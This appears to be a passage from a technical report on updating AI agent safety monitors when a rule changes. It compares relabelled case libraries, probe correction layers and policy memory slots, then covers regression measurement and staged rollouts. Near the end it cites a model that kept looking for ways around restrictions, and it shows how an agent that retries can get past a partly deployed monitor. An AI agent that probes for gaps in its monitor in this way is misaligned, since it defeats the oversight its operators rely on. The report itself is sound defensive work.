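In the last row, the monitor still follows the old rule even though people have corrected more than half of the outdated precedents. Lu and colleagues suggest finding the affected precedents by searching for keywords and for cases similar to a few examples, then having moderators check the results. Both searches could miss installs that run through scripts.

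The exemption for approved patches is harder because the command that installs one looks much like any other public install. Among its nearest precedents, ordinary installs may therefore outvote the few approved patches. The company could avoid this only if the summaries recorded whether the security team had approved the release. If the summarising model leaves that fact out, relabelling the precedents cannot restore it.

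### The RedNotes test

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. The policy change added four exemptions, including one for factual statements about a single person that don't generalise to a whole gender. These exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts, or 20%. The library held 40,000 of the posts, and the test set had 5,000 others.

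After the change, CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. Precision is the share of posts assigned to a risk level that belong there, and recall is the share of posts at that level that the monitor finds. A fine-tuned model's scores fell much further, from 77.2% to 65.1% for precision and from 76.6% to 65.6% for recall. A model prompted without examples started at 49.8% on both measures and fell to 45.9% for precision and 46.1% for recall.

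The comparison with fine-tuning depends on whether the researchers retrained that model on the revised labels, and neither the paper nor its appendices say. The scores themselves offer a clue. Suppose nobody updates a monitor that was right on a share a of the posts. It stays right on the same unchanged posts, but on a changed post it is right only if its old mistake happens to match the new label. With four risk levels and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, its new score would be about

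0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)/3

The table applies this to the average recall of each method, treating recall as the share of posts judged correctly.

| Method | Recall before | Estimate if nobody updated it | Recall reported after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 68.2% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Prompt with fixed examples | 64.9% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
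| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Prompt without examples | 49.8% | 43.2% | 46.1% |

The researchers deliberately kept the old examples in the fixed-example prompt, and they used Llama Guard with its original weights. Both scored within half a point of the estimate. The fine-tuned model scored within three points, so it probably never saw the revised labels either. Class-RAG's score also looks like that of a system with an outdated library, although it was designed specifically so that people could edit the library.

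The prompted model may have been at a similar disadvantage. Its prompt included policy information, but Lu and colleagues say they used the exemption rules only to construct the test. If the prompt didn't contain the exemptions, the model couldn't apply them. So the test doesn't show that relabelling precedents works better than editing a prompt or retraining on the same new labels.

It does show that relabelling can change a monitor's verdicts without changing any of its models. Lu and colleagues don't score the changed posts separately, but if CaseLaw's recall on the unchanged posts stayed at 83.9%, its overall score implies that it was right on about 78% of the changed ones.

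If the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 precedents needed new labels. A smaller library would need fewer, but CaseLaw would also be less accurate. Its F1 under the original policy was 83.8 with 40,000 precedents, 72.3 with 5,000 and 64.0 with 1,000. It also fell to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many precedents as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three-quarters of the precedents had near-duplicates in the library. The company therefore couldn't make up for a small library by adding hundreds of copies of one install command.

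Suppose the company's library contained the 2,000 public installs from its old training set. At 20 seconds each, one person could relabel them in about 11 hours, or ten people in just over an hour. Retraining would require the same relabelling and then a training run, which the case library avoids. The company may still have to adjust the precedents' thresholds, using a separate set of cases labelled under the new rule.

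### Correction layers

A company that already has a trained classifier can leave it unchanged and correct its verdicts afterwards. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) do this in *Regime-Conditional Verification* with probes, the same kind of very small classifier that Anthropic uses to screen Claude's traffic. Their probes take the safety classifier's internal activations as input. The safety classifier is a fine-tuned language model, so its activations can contain information that its verdict doesn't use. For example, the company's classifier might represent which registry a command uses even though it has learned to permit every registry.

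The developers label examples under their own policy and train the probes to estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong:

q = σ(wᵧᵀZ + bᵧ)

The formula is the same as for Anthropic's probe, but Z is now the safety classifier's activations, and each verdict y, "safe" or "unsafe", has its own weights. After a calibration step, the system flips any verdict whose q is above 0.5. The weights are separate because the signs of a missed violation, the only way a "safe" verdict can be wrong, differ from those of over-blocking, the only way an "unsafe" verdict can be wrong. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared one in all 60 comparisons.

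Sandoval and Topcu tried this on three open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver, with two datasets of prompts and chatbot answers. GPT-5-Nano labelled every item under the written policy. In all six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes brought the verdicts closer to the policy and caught between 29% and 81% of the violations the classifier had missed. On one dataset, Llama Guard 3's agreement with the policy rose from 86.4% to 92.6%, but its over-blocking rate also rose, from 4.9% to 8.0%.

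Each probe has only a few thousand weights, but the researchers used about 13,100 labelled items to fit and calibrate the probes on the larger dataset and 9,400 on the smaller. Labels from a model are cheap, but the probes also learn the labelling model's mistakes. On one dataset, WildGuard's own verdicts matched the human annotators' labels 98.7% of the time, but only 95.7% of the time after correction towards GPT-5-Nano's labels.

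The study's nearest equivalent to a new rule is a clause that counts agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver weren't trained to enforce this clause. On one dataset, their detection rates were about 12 percentage points lower for this clause than for the clauses they were trained on. The probes narrowed the gap to 1.8 points or less. On the other dataset, the probes also improved both models' detection but left a larger gap.

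Most of that gain wasn't specific to the clause. Beaver's probes caught about the same share of missed violations for each clause, and detection improved more on the new clause only because Beaver had missed more of its violations to begin with. For Llama Guard 3, the probes did 7 points better on the new clause than on the other clauses in one dataset, but not in the second. The policy also contained the clause from the start, so the researchers never compared verdicts before and after an edit, and they didn't test removing a prohibition.

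The method needs the classifier's activations, which a company can read if it runs an open model on its own servers but usually can't if it pays for a hosted one. A hosted classifier may still return a confidence score, but with only that score, the probe caught 22% of the violations Llama Guard 3 missed on the larger dataset, compared with 70% when it had the activations.

### Changed traffic and changed rules

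Sandoval and Topcu also report that their system repaired 79 of 100 episodes of "drift", in which the traffic changed but the policy did not, without changing the classifier. The researchers kept ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then gradually increased the share of one category at a time in simulated traffic. An alarm went off when the probes' estimates suggested that the classifier was making more mistakes.

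The alarm needs no labels, but each repair does. After an alarm, the system got 300 new labels to refit the probes and 300 more to test them. It could retry with more labels, for up to four attempts. The median episode used 600 labels, and the maximum was 1,500. Giving the system all the labels the dataset could supply, up to 3,720 in an episode, raised the number of repairs only to 87.

A repair counted as successful if the refitted probes came within 5 percentage points of pre-drift performance on both violations caught and over-blocking. That standard is fairly loose. The new probes caught more violations than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The share of violations caught also had a standard error of 3 to 7 points on a test of 300 items, so some outcomes were due to chance.

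The researchers fine-tuned the classifier for one episode that the probes had failed to repair. They trained it five times on 480 labelled examples, using a different random seed each time. Each run took about six minutes on one A100 chip. Few times for updating a monitor's weights have been published, and this one is for a far smaller job than retraining from scratch. The classifier caught 6.3 percentage points more violations on average, but four of the five versions exceeded the limit on over-blocking. After the researchers fitted new probes with 300 more labels, all five versions met the standard, with over-blocking at about 3.3%.

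Fine-tuning may not have been necessary in this episode. The original classifier with refitted probes failed an earlier test of only 300 items, but it met the standard on the larger test set used for these results. The episode is better evidence that fine-tuning can cause over-blocking, and that a correction layer can reduce it, than that some cases require fine-tuning.

An alarm like this responds to changed traffic rather than changed rules, so the company's ban wouldn't set it off. Agents send the same installs on the day of the decision as the day before, and the probes still judge them by the old policy. Somebody would have to start the update by hand. Because changed cases are so rare in live traffic, the 300 labels would have to come from a search of the logs for public installs, with plenty of approved patches included so that the probes don't learn to reverse their verdict on every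 install.

### Rules as memory slots

The third method starts from the written rule, as a prompt does, but turns it into numbers before any case arrives. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, use a language model and a small "compiler" to convert each policy's description into a slot, a set of eight directions in a space of 256 dimensions. The same language model converts a user's request and the chatbot's answer into a single vector of length 1 in that space. The system then measures how much of this vector lies along the directions in each slot:

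eₚ = ‖Uₚᵀz‖²

Here z is the vector for the case and Uₚ holds the directions for policy p. The result, which the researchers call energy, runs from 0 to 1. In a test on unsafe answers, the slots for policies that an answer had broken averaged 0.62, and the other slots averaged 0.10. The system bases its verdict only on seven numbers that summarise all the energies, including the highest, the second highest and the average.

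Adding a rule takes one new slot, which needs a description but no labelled examples. The existing slots keep their directions and energies. The order of the slots doesn't matter. By contrast, a version of the monitor that read the policies as one list of text changed its top-ranked policy in 28.3% of unsafe cases when the researchers shuffled the list. But a new slot can still alter verdicts on unrelated cases, because it changes the average energy and sometimes the highest.

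The researchers tested this by adding the 20 policies of the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset to a monitor that hadn't been trained on it. With the descriptions alone, the monitor reached 92% of the detection score of a version trained on all the datasets. It was much worse at identifying which policy an answer had broken, scoring 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 labelled examples per policy, or up to 1,000 in total, it reached 93% of the fully trained version's score on that task.

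That second step is a small round of retraining that updates the language model's adapted weights, the compiler and the part that gives the verdict, so it can also shift the existing slots. To limit this, Bei and colleagues mix in examples of earlier policies. They added five sets of policies one after another, which took the memory from 14 slots to 77. After the last addition, the detection score on the four earlier sets had fallen by an average of 1.6% from its level just after each set was added. None of these additions revised or contradicted an existing policy.

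The new slots may also have contributed little to the 92%. In another experiment, the researchers trained five monitors, each without one of the five datasets or its policies, and tested each monitor on the dataset it had missed. Even without slots for the relevant policies, ranking answers by their highest energy put an unsafe answer above a safe one 93.0% of the time on average. With the slots and the training, the figure was 95.8%. The datasets cover many of the same kinds of harm, so a slot for violence in one can detect violence in another. The company's ban lacks this overlap. An ordinary install from a public registry looks nothing like violence or fraud, so the monitor would have to rely on the new slot alone to detect it.

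The same experiment suggests that deleting a slot may not lift a ban, since neighbouring slots can keep flagging the conduct. Exemptions look even harder, because the verdict depends on seven numbers with no record of which slot each came from. The system therefore can't treat a slot for approved patches differently from a slot for a prohibition, and a patch that closely matched the exemption would have a high energy and look more like a violation. The company would have to write the exemption into the description of the ban and rely on the compiler to capture it. Bei and colleagues tested lists of harms but no exemptions of this kind.

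### What each route needs

| | Case library | Correction layer | Memory slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people change | Labels on precedents | Probes on the classifier | Policy descriptions |
| Labels used in the tests | About 8,000 for one revision | 9,400 to 13,100 for a policy; usually 600 for a drift repair | None to add a slot; 50 per policy to align it |
| Access to model internals | None for an update | The classifier's activations | The model's weights, to align a slot |
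| Similar past cases | Essential, with the right labels | Needed as training examples | Not needed to add a slot |
| Likely failure on the company's ban | Ordinary installs outvote approved patches | Probes flip approved patches too | The exemption counts as another prohibition |

The label counts aren't directly comparable. The RedNotes revision affected a fifth of all posts, while the company's ban affects one action in 200. The 600 labels used to repair drift helped probes keep up with new traffic under an old policy, and a rule that reverses earlier verdicts could need more labels.

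A company would have to build a case library or a slot memory well before an emergency. NoteCap alone took 100,000 annotated posts to train, and CaseLaw needed 40,000 labelled precedents on top of that. A correction layer is the only one of the three that a company could add to an existing classifier after the incident, provided it can access the classifier's activations. Fitting the probes doesn't require specialised chips, so most of the time would go into finding and labelling the installs.

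During the two days of retraining, the company could apply the probes only to package installs. A badly fitted probe could still block the approved patches, but it would cause no new errors on database queries or file deletions.

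## Regressions on cases the new rule does not touch

Most of the company's 10,000 actions an hour have nothing to do with package registries, but updating the monitor can still change its verdicts on them. After an update to enforce the new ban, the monitor might also start blocking database queries it used to approve, or allowing file deletions it used to block.

### The negative flip rate

The word "regression" comes from software engineering, and researchers at Amazon turned the idea into a standard measure for machine learning. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced it for image classifiers, and Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied it to text classifiers. Both count negative flips, or cases that go from right to wrong. For N test cases, the negative flip rate is

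NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[oldᵢ = yᵢ and newᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

Here yᵢ is the correct label for case i, oldᵢ and newᵢ are the two models' answers, and 1[...] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Errors that both models make, such as the six that appeared in Jev-Guard's safety output both before and after the edit, don't count.

Some papers calculate the regression rate as a share of the cases the old model got right, rather than of all cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this method, and Anthropic calculated its 2% figure for Claude Code's updated classifier the same way. The choice matters little if the old model was nearly always right, but if it was right only half the time, this method gives twice the rate.

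### Two correct labels for one case

The formula assumes that each case has one correct label. After a policy change, each changed case has two, one under the old rule and one under the new, so a verdict that was correct under the old rule should flip. The invented results below show the size of this problem. The old monitor permitted all 40 changed cases, as the old rule required.

| | Old monitor | Edited prompt | Retrained monitor |
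|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cases right under the new rule | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Unchanged cases right | 152 of 160 | 146 of 160 | 150 of 160 |
| Unchanged cases broken by the update | | 8 | 10 |
| Unchanged cases fixed by the update | | 2 | 8 |
| Overall accuracy under the new rule | 76% | 88% | 93% |

The number of negative flips depends on which labels the company uses.

| Labels used | Edited prompt | Retrained monitor |
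|---|---|---|
| Old labels for both versions | 38 of 200 (19%) | 46 of 200 (23%) |
| Old labels for the old monitor, new labels for the update | 18 of 200 (9%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| New labels for both versions | 8 of 200 (4%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Unchanged cases only | 8 of 160 (5%) | 10 of 160 (6.3%) |

Under the old labels, every install that the monitor correctly starts to block counts as a negative flip. The retrained monitor looks worse mainly because it enforces the ban better, and a monitor with no update would score a perfect 0%.

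Scoring each version under the rule in force at the time removes that problem, but it also counts as regressions the installs that the new rule forbids and the updated monitor still permits. Those are real errors, but fidelity already measures them, and counting them here reverses the ranking of the two monitors.

Using the new labels throughout gives the right number of regressions in this example, but the rate depends on how many changed cases the company collected. If it added another 200 changed cases, the edited prompt's rate would fall from 4% to 2% with the same eight regressions.

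The solution is to leave the changed cases out. Let yᵢ be the correct label under the old version and yᵢ′ the correct label under the new one, and let U be the set of cases for which the two are equal. The restricted rate is

NFR(U) = (1/|U|) Σ 1[oldᵢ = yᵢ and newᵢ ≠ yᵢ], summed over the cases in U

where |U| is the number of unchanged cases. The company can report this rate next to fidelity without counting any case twice.

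When Yan and colleagues expanded an image classifier from 500 categories to 1,000, they measured negative flips only on images from the original categories. Those images kept their labels, so the researchers could tell which images to include from the category alone. But a policy change can alter the labels of only some cases in a category, so the company needs labels for the same cases under both the old and new policies. Tian and colleagues produce both kinds of labels when they relabel Pinterest's golden set.

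### Reading the comparison

The retrained monitor is more accurate than the one with the edited prompt, even on the unchanged cases, where it gets 150 right against 146. But it has more regressions on those cases, ten against eight. It fixed all eight of the old monitor's mistakes there, so all ten of its errors are new. The monitor with the edited prompt makes 14 errors, six of which the old monitor also made.

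Whether regressions count against an update depends on how much worse a new error is than an old one. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that users learn what a model can do and may develop ways of coping with its mistakes. For example, a company's developers may already have a standing approval for a harmless command that the monitor always blocks, but nothing ready for one it started blocking this morning. The argument is weaker for missed violations, because a dangerous deletion does the same damage whether or not the monitor used to catch it.

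The difference between eight and ten errors could also easily be chance. With 160 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 10% for the edited prompt and about 3% to 11% for the retrained monitor. The company would learn more by reading the broken cases than by comparing the totals. If the retrained monitor's ten errors are all on approved patches, one fault in the training data probably explains them. Errors scattered over database queries, deletions and messages would be harder to repair.

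Regressions matter more in live traffic than in the test set, because the new rule changes only 50 of the 10,000 verdicts an hour. The edited prompt corrects about 38 of those 50, so if it broke more than 0.38% of the other 9,950, it would break more verdicts than it fixed. The live regression rate should be well below the 5% in the example, because the company deliberately included difficult cases in the test, such as approved patches. But even zero regressions in 160 cases wouldn't rule out a rate of 1.9%, which would mean almost 190 broken verdicts an hour. Ruling out 0.38% would take about 800 ordinary cases with no regressions.

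### Why retraining breaks old verdicts

Retraining can cause regressions even if nothing about the task has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies that replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images (the negative flip rate). Many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and each set puts the boundary between categories in a slightly different place.

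Text classifiers behave similarly. Xie and colleagues retrained BERT, a widely used language model of the time, on seven tasks, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point, but 4.3% of cases flipped from right to wrong. At that rate, about seven of the company's 160 unchanged cases would flip without any new rule. The company could find out how many of its ten regressions came from the ban by training a second copy with another seed and checking which ones recur.

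Retraining causes fewer regressions when it starts from the old weights. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied classifiers that receive additional training examples. On banking questions, retraining from the original general model gave a negative flip rate of 3.0%, while continuing from the old classifier gave 1.6%. On requests to a virtual assistant, the rate fell less, from 3.3% to 2.8%. These results favor continuing to train the company's current monitor, but that monitor's weights also contain the old rule.

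New categories cause further regressions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the margin, the gap between a model's score for the correct category and its highest score for any other. Adding categories pushes the existing ones closer together and shrinks the margins. Suppose the monitor scores an action 2.0 for "product dependency", the correct category, and 1.5 for the runner-up. The margin is 0.5, so a fairly small shift in either score can change the answer. Confident answers can flip too, if the model has relied on a misleading cue. Added categories matter most when the company splits "package install" in two. The ban itself adds no category, because the monitor still returns either "permitted" or "forbidden".

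A new rule can also directly cause errors on similar cases. The retrained monitor may learn to treat outside addresses as suspicious and start blocking harmless downloads, much as Sandoval and Topcu's fine-tuned classifier blocked too much.

### Why a prompt edit breaks old verdicts

Editing the prompt does not change the model's weights, but inserting a ban makes the prompt longer and can change the position of other rules. Li and colleagues found in a shuffling test that order alone can change verdicts. Strong wording, such as "never" or "under no circumstances", may also make the model stricter about other network commands.

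*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) counts the answers that prompt edits fix and break, although it doesn't test monitors. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models over up to three rounds, and the researchers compared each model's answers under the first prompt and the chosen one. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the chosen prompt fixed 31 of GPT-4o-mini's answers and broke 23, a net gain of eight correct answers out of 393.

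In the task closest to monitoring, the model had to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under American law. The new prompt fixed eight of GPT-4o-mini's 49 answers and broke nine, a net loss of one. Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the negative flip rate ranged from 0 to 18%. These were large edits, in which GPT-5 could rewrite any part of the prompt, so adding one rule would probably do less damage. The results also don't separate the effects of length, order and emphasis. The company could roughly separate them by inserting a harmless rule of the same length in the same place and running the tests again.

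Rewording a prompt to repair regressions may improve it on the test cases without improving it on others. In Mitra and Mahmud's study, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the cases used to choose the prompt but by only 5.2 on cases kept separate. In an exploratory test, showing GPT-5 which answers its last edit had broken reduced the number of changed answers by about 40% but did not improve accuracy on new cases. If the company rewords the ban to fix its eight regressions, it should check the final wording on cases that the ban does not affect and that nobody looked at while editing.

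A prompt-conditioned monitor can also regress when nobody edits its prompt, because the provider may update the underlying model. Mitra and Mahmud cite work by Ma and colleagues in which updates to hosted language models used to detect toxic comments turned 10.9% of individual predictions from right to wrong. A company that uses a hosted model should therefore lock the model version before it tests a policy edit. Otherwise it won't know whether the edit or a model update caused a new error.

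### Remedies that can preserve the old rule

Researchers have found several ways to reduce negative flips in retrained models. The table shows some of their better results and some failures.

| Remedy | What changed in the update | NFR without it | NFR with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Only the random start | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Focal distillation | 500 new image categories | 8.05% | 7.07% |
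| Ensemble of 16 models | Only the random start | 6.44% | 1.70% |
| Margin preservation | New image categories | 9.15% | 6.02% |
| Weight interpolation | More examples of banking questions | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Weight interpolation | A new category of news | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Compatibility adapter | Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 10.27% | 6.10% |
| Compatibility adapter | Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 3.09% | 3.33% |

The studies behind the table all give each case one fixed label, so it is safe to train the new model to copy the old one where the old one was right. A policy change alters the correct label for some cases, and the same copying can then teach the new monitor the old rule.

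Distillation trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs. In the focal version, Yan and colleagues add this penalty to the usual training loss for each example:

penalty = (α + βc) × d

d is the distance between the two models' outputs, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α set to 1 and β to 5, training pushes the new model to imitate the old one six times as strongly where the old one was right as where it was wrong.

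For an ordinary install from a public registry, the old monitor's output is "permitted". If the developers judge that output by the old label, c is 1, and the penalty pulls the new monitor towards "permitted" with a weight of 6. Relabelling the example lowers the weight to 1, but the penalty still pulls the new monitor towards the wrong answer. The company should set the weight to zero for the changed examples. This would exclude only about 2,000 of its 100,000 training examples from the penalty, so it should keep most of the benefit, though none of these studies tested this.

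Ricci and colleagues also distil from the old model, but they add a second teacher trained on all the categories, old and new. During training they raise the scores of the new categories, which forces the model to learn wider margins for the old ones. This protects old verdicts at some risk to new ones. In the version that reached 6.02%, the overall error rate rose from 32.9% to 34.1%. Another version reached 6.09% without that increase.

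Weight interpolation is simpler. Schumann and colleagues take a weighted average of the old and new models' weights:

θ = αθ(old) + (1 − α)θ(new)

A larger α moves the model back towards its old behaviour. Developers can try several values without training again, and running the result takes no more compute than running a single model. But when the update had added categories, accuracy on them fell rapidly to zero once the old weights dominated. The ban could disappear the same way, so the company would have to measure fidelity as well as regressions at each α.

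The compatibility adapter is a small set of extra weights for an updated language model. While training it, Echterhoff and colleagues check whether the adapted model predicts each token correctly. If it does, the adapter learns from the new model, and otherwise it learns from the old one. This would be counterproductive after a rule change, because whenever the monitor wrongly permitted a public install, training would make it imitate the old monitor, which also permitted the install.

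Part of the adapter's best result also comes from higher accuracy. Llama 2 with the adapter scored 79.5% on that task, up from 72.9%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes overall tends to make fewer new ones. The method did little when the new model was already much better than the old one. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the method might carry over the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

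Ensembles avoid the problem because they don't need to copy the old model. Several new models, trained with different seeds on the new labels, vote or average their scores, which cancels out some of the chance differences. Xie and colleagues found that ensembles of five cut negative flips by 55.9% on average when the type of model stayed the same, while distillation cut them by 30.6%. When they moved to a larger model, distillation did better, cutting flips by 36.3% while ensembles cut them by 20.6%. Running five models on every action takes a lot of compute, but Schumann and colleagues found that averaging the weights of several new models into one also reduces flips. The company could use that method without adding the old weights.

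Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, offer a variant that may suit policy changes better. They studied chatbots that, after training on human preferences, refuse harmless questions they used to answer well. With one common training method and a Chinese dataset on values and safety, GPT-4 Turbo judged 53.6% of the new answers worse than the old ones. FlipGuard reduced this to 28.0% by adding training on the preferred answer when the new model had become less likely than the old one to give it. If the company has revised its labels, the preferred answer for a public install is to block it, so the added training would support the new rule.

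A more cautious option is to leave the old monitor as it is and add a separate check that can only block. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses this structure for a model that answers questions about images. The added part can only make the model decline to answer, and the researchers set its threshold to limit how many correct answers are lost. Like the probes in a correction layer, the company's added check could be limited to package installs. It would suit a new ban but couldn't loosen an existing rule.

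### Choosing tests in a hurry

It would help to know in advance which verdicts an update is likely to break. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signals on six updates to open language models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signals included the new model's confidence and how far its outputs had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best on every task or for every update, and combining them rarely helped.

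The multiple-choice results are the most relevant to a monitor that picks from a few verdicts. In these results, the new model's low confidence was the best sign of a negative flip, meaning a question that the old model answered correctly and the new model got wrong. When a random negative flip was compared with a random question that both models answered correctly, the new model was less confident on the negative flip 82 to 85% of the time on the main benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing.

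That figure is less useful than it looks. If the company knows the old verdict was correct, it already has the label and can run the new monitor to check whether it errs. The company needs a warning sign for cases without labels, and when Sheng and Lu included every question, the figure fell to between 59 and 63%. Low confidence probably also picks out many questions that both models get wrong.

The old model's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but hardly at all on one of the coding benchmarks. A test set made up only of cases where the old model was unsure could therefore miss many regressions.

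Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In one update this caught 40% of the negative flips, but it also replaced correct answers from the new model, and only one of the three examples they describe had a clear net gain. The company would have to exclude package installs from this fallback, or the old monitor would permit them again. Sheng and Lu leave system prompt changes for future work, so the signals may behave differently when only the policy text changes.

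Because there is no reliable warning sign, the company should test widely. Cases the new rule does not touch keep their old labels, so once someone has removed everything that might involve an install, the company can rerun its old test cases without relabelling them. At 13 seconds each, with twenty running at once, 2,000 cases take about 22 minutes. A retrained monitor must be tested on cases that were not in its training data.

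If there is time for only 160 cases, the company might choose 60 that are close to the ban, such as approved patches, mirror installs and other downloads, and 60 spread evenly over its other rules. The remaining 40 could be a random sample of ordinary actions, in case the update breaks something that nobody thought to connect with packages.

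## Running old and new versions side by side

Tests on stored cases can't cover everything an updated monitor will encounter in live use. For this reason, software operators often use a staged rollout, running the new version alongside the old one and gradually handing decisions over to it. The company could do the same with its monitor, but some agents can still install packages from public registries until the handover is complete.

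### The steps of a staged rollout

A staged rollout can begin with a silent run, in which the new version judges a copy of each live action but its verdicts have no effect. Reviewers then compare its verdicts with the old version's. Suppose that in one hour the version with the edited prompt blocks 38 of the company's 50 changed cases and differs from the old version on 20 of the other 9,950 actions. The reviewers then have 58 disagreements to read instead of 10,000 verdicts. The comparison won't reveal the 12 forbidden installs that both versions permit, so the company should also search the hour's logs for those.

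Silent runs can reveal faults that tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a small agent system's output for fabricated content. On its first silent run, the monitor wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as filler text. About ten sources used such ratings legitimately, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the fault that day, and the monitor then ran silently for 26 days without another alarm.

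Anthropic's silent run took about as long. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the small probe passed about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The company can't wait a month to enforce an urgent ban. At 10,000 actions an hour, it could learn a lot from a single hour, though an hour at night might miss the installs that developers' agents make in the morning.

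A silent run can't show how agents react to the new version's denials, because only the old version's verdicts are enforced. It also can't show whether the new verdicts will take effect once somebody switches them on. Shortly before switching his monitor to enforcement, Wu found that the program never loaded the setting that controlled enforcement. He fixed that, but for another day the monitor's findings could not affect the system's quality scores, although its reports were labelled as if they did. The company should therefore have an agent try to install a harmless test package and check that the denial stops the installation.

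Next, the new version handles a small share of real decisions. Engineers call this share the canary and compare it with the rest of the traffic. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. The small share limits the damage but makes the fault easy to miss unless engineers track errors separately for each version.

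A 5% canary would send the company's new monitor 500 actions an hour, including only two or three changed cases on average. About 8% of hours would include none. The canary is therefore a poor test of the ban, but it can reveal crashes, slow verdicts and agents that get stuck after a denial.

If the canary works, the company increases the new version's share in steps. It should decide beforehand what would stop the rollout, because the people who built the update will want it to succeed. Wu set his conditions before reading the silent run's data. Every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, and days without alarms had to use almost no model calls.

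Many rollout systems automatically return to the old version if errors rise. If the company's system did this after any increase in blocked actions, it would cancel the ban even when the ban was working as intended. Blocks should rise by about 38 an hour, all of them on public installs, and only a rise elsewhere should stop the rollout. No rise at all would also be a warning sign. When Wu's monitor raised no alarms in 12 days of enforcement, he reported its precision as undefined because there were no alarms to check.

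### Text edits and new weights

If the company edits the prompt, the old and new versions use the same model, so it only has to send each action to the monitor twice, once with each policy. This doubles the monitor's computing during the silent run, unless the company sends only package installs and a sample of other actions a second time. To go back, the company selects the old text again.

Running a retrained monitor alongside the old one requires a second model in memory. Google describes blue/green deployment, which keeps two complete copies of a system and moves traffic between them. It needs twice the resources, but switching back is easy. The silent run is more useful after retraining than after a prompt edit, because developers can check the new monitor's threshold on live scores before it blocks any actions.

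In either case, going back to the old version also restores the old rule. If the new monitor fails, the company needs another way to stop public installs while it fixes the monitor.

### The cost of caution

Let r be the number of actions an hour and u(t) the share that the new version decides at time t. During a rollout of T hours, the number of actions judged under the old rule is

E = r ∫₀ᵀ (1 − u(t)) dt

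If the share rises evenly from 0 to 1 over six hours, half the traffic on average is still under the old rule, so E is 10,000 × 6 × ½ = 30,000 actions, of which 150 are changed cases. The table compares this with other schedules.

| Schedule | Actions under the old rule | Changed cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 0 | 0 |
| Ten minutes at 5%, ten at 50%, then everything | About 2,400 | 12 |
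| One silent hour, one hour at 5%, one at 50%, then everything | 24,500 | About 123 |
| Evenly over six hours | 30,000 | 150 |
| Six hours at 5%, then everything | 57,000 | 285 |

Early stages leave the most changed cases under the old rule because it still applies to nearly all the traffic. The schedule with a silent hour takes half as long as the even six-hour rollout, but it leaves almost as many changed cases under the old rule.

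A gradual rollout also limits the damage from a bad update. Suppose the new version blocks everything, and the company takes 25 minutes to notice and switch back. Releasing the update everywhere at once would block about 4,170 actions in that time, while the even six-hour rollout would block about 145. The slower rollout therefore avoids some 4,000 false blocks if the update is broken, but lets through up to 150 more violations if it works.

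If a false block and a missed violation were equally bad, the slower rollout would be worthwhile when the chance of such a failure was above roughly 4%. If a missed violation was ten times as bad, the chance would have to be above roughly 27%. With malware in circulation, the company would probably put more weight on missed violations. The calculation assumes that people would notice the failure equally fast with either rollout, but a fault that affects a small share of traffic is harder to see.

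### When both versions are live

While the rollout is under way, the same install can get different verdicts depending on which version judges it. This matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent that receives a denial may simply try again. If each attempt goes to a random version, the old one always permits the install and the new one always blocks it, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

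1 − uᵏ

When half the traffic has moved to the new version, an agent that tries three times has an 87.5% chance of installing the package. When 90% has moved, the chance is still 27%. Such persistence is a practical concern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that often kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

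The company can prevent this by assigning each agent session to one version. Google recommends something similar for long computing jobs, partly because comparisons between versions become unreliable when one job uses both. It also advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes.

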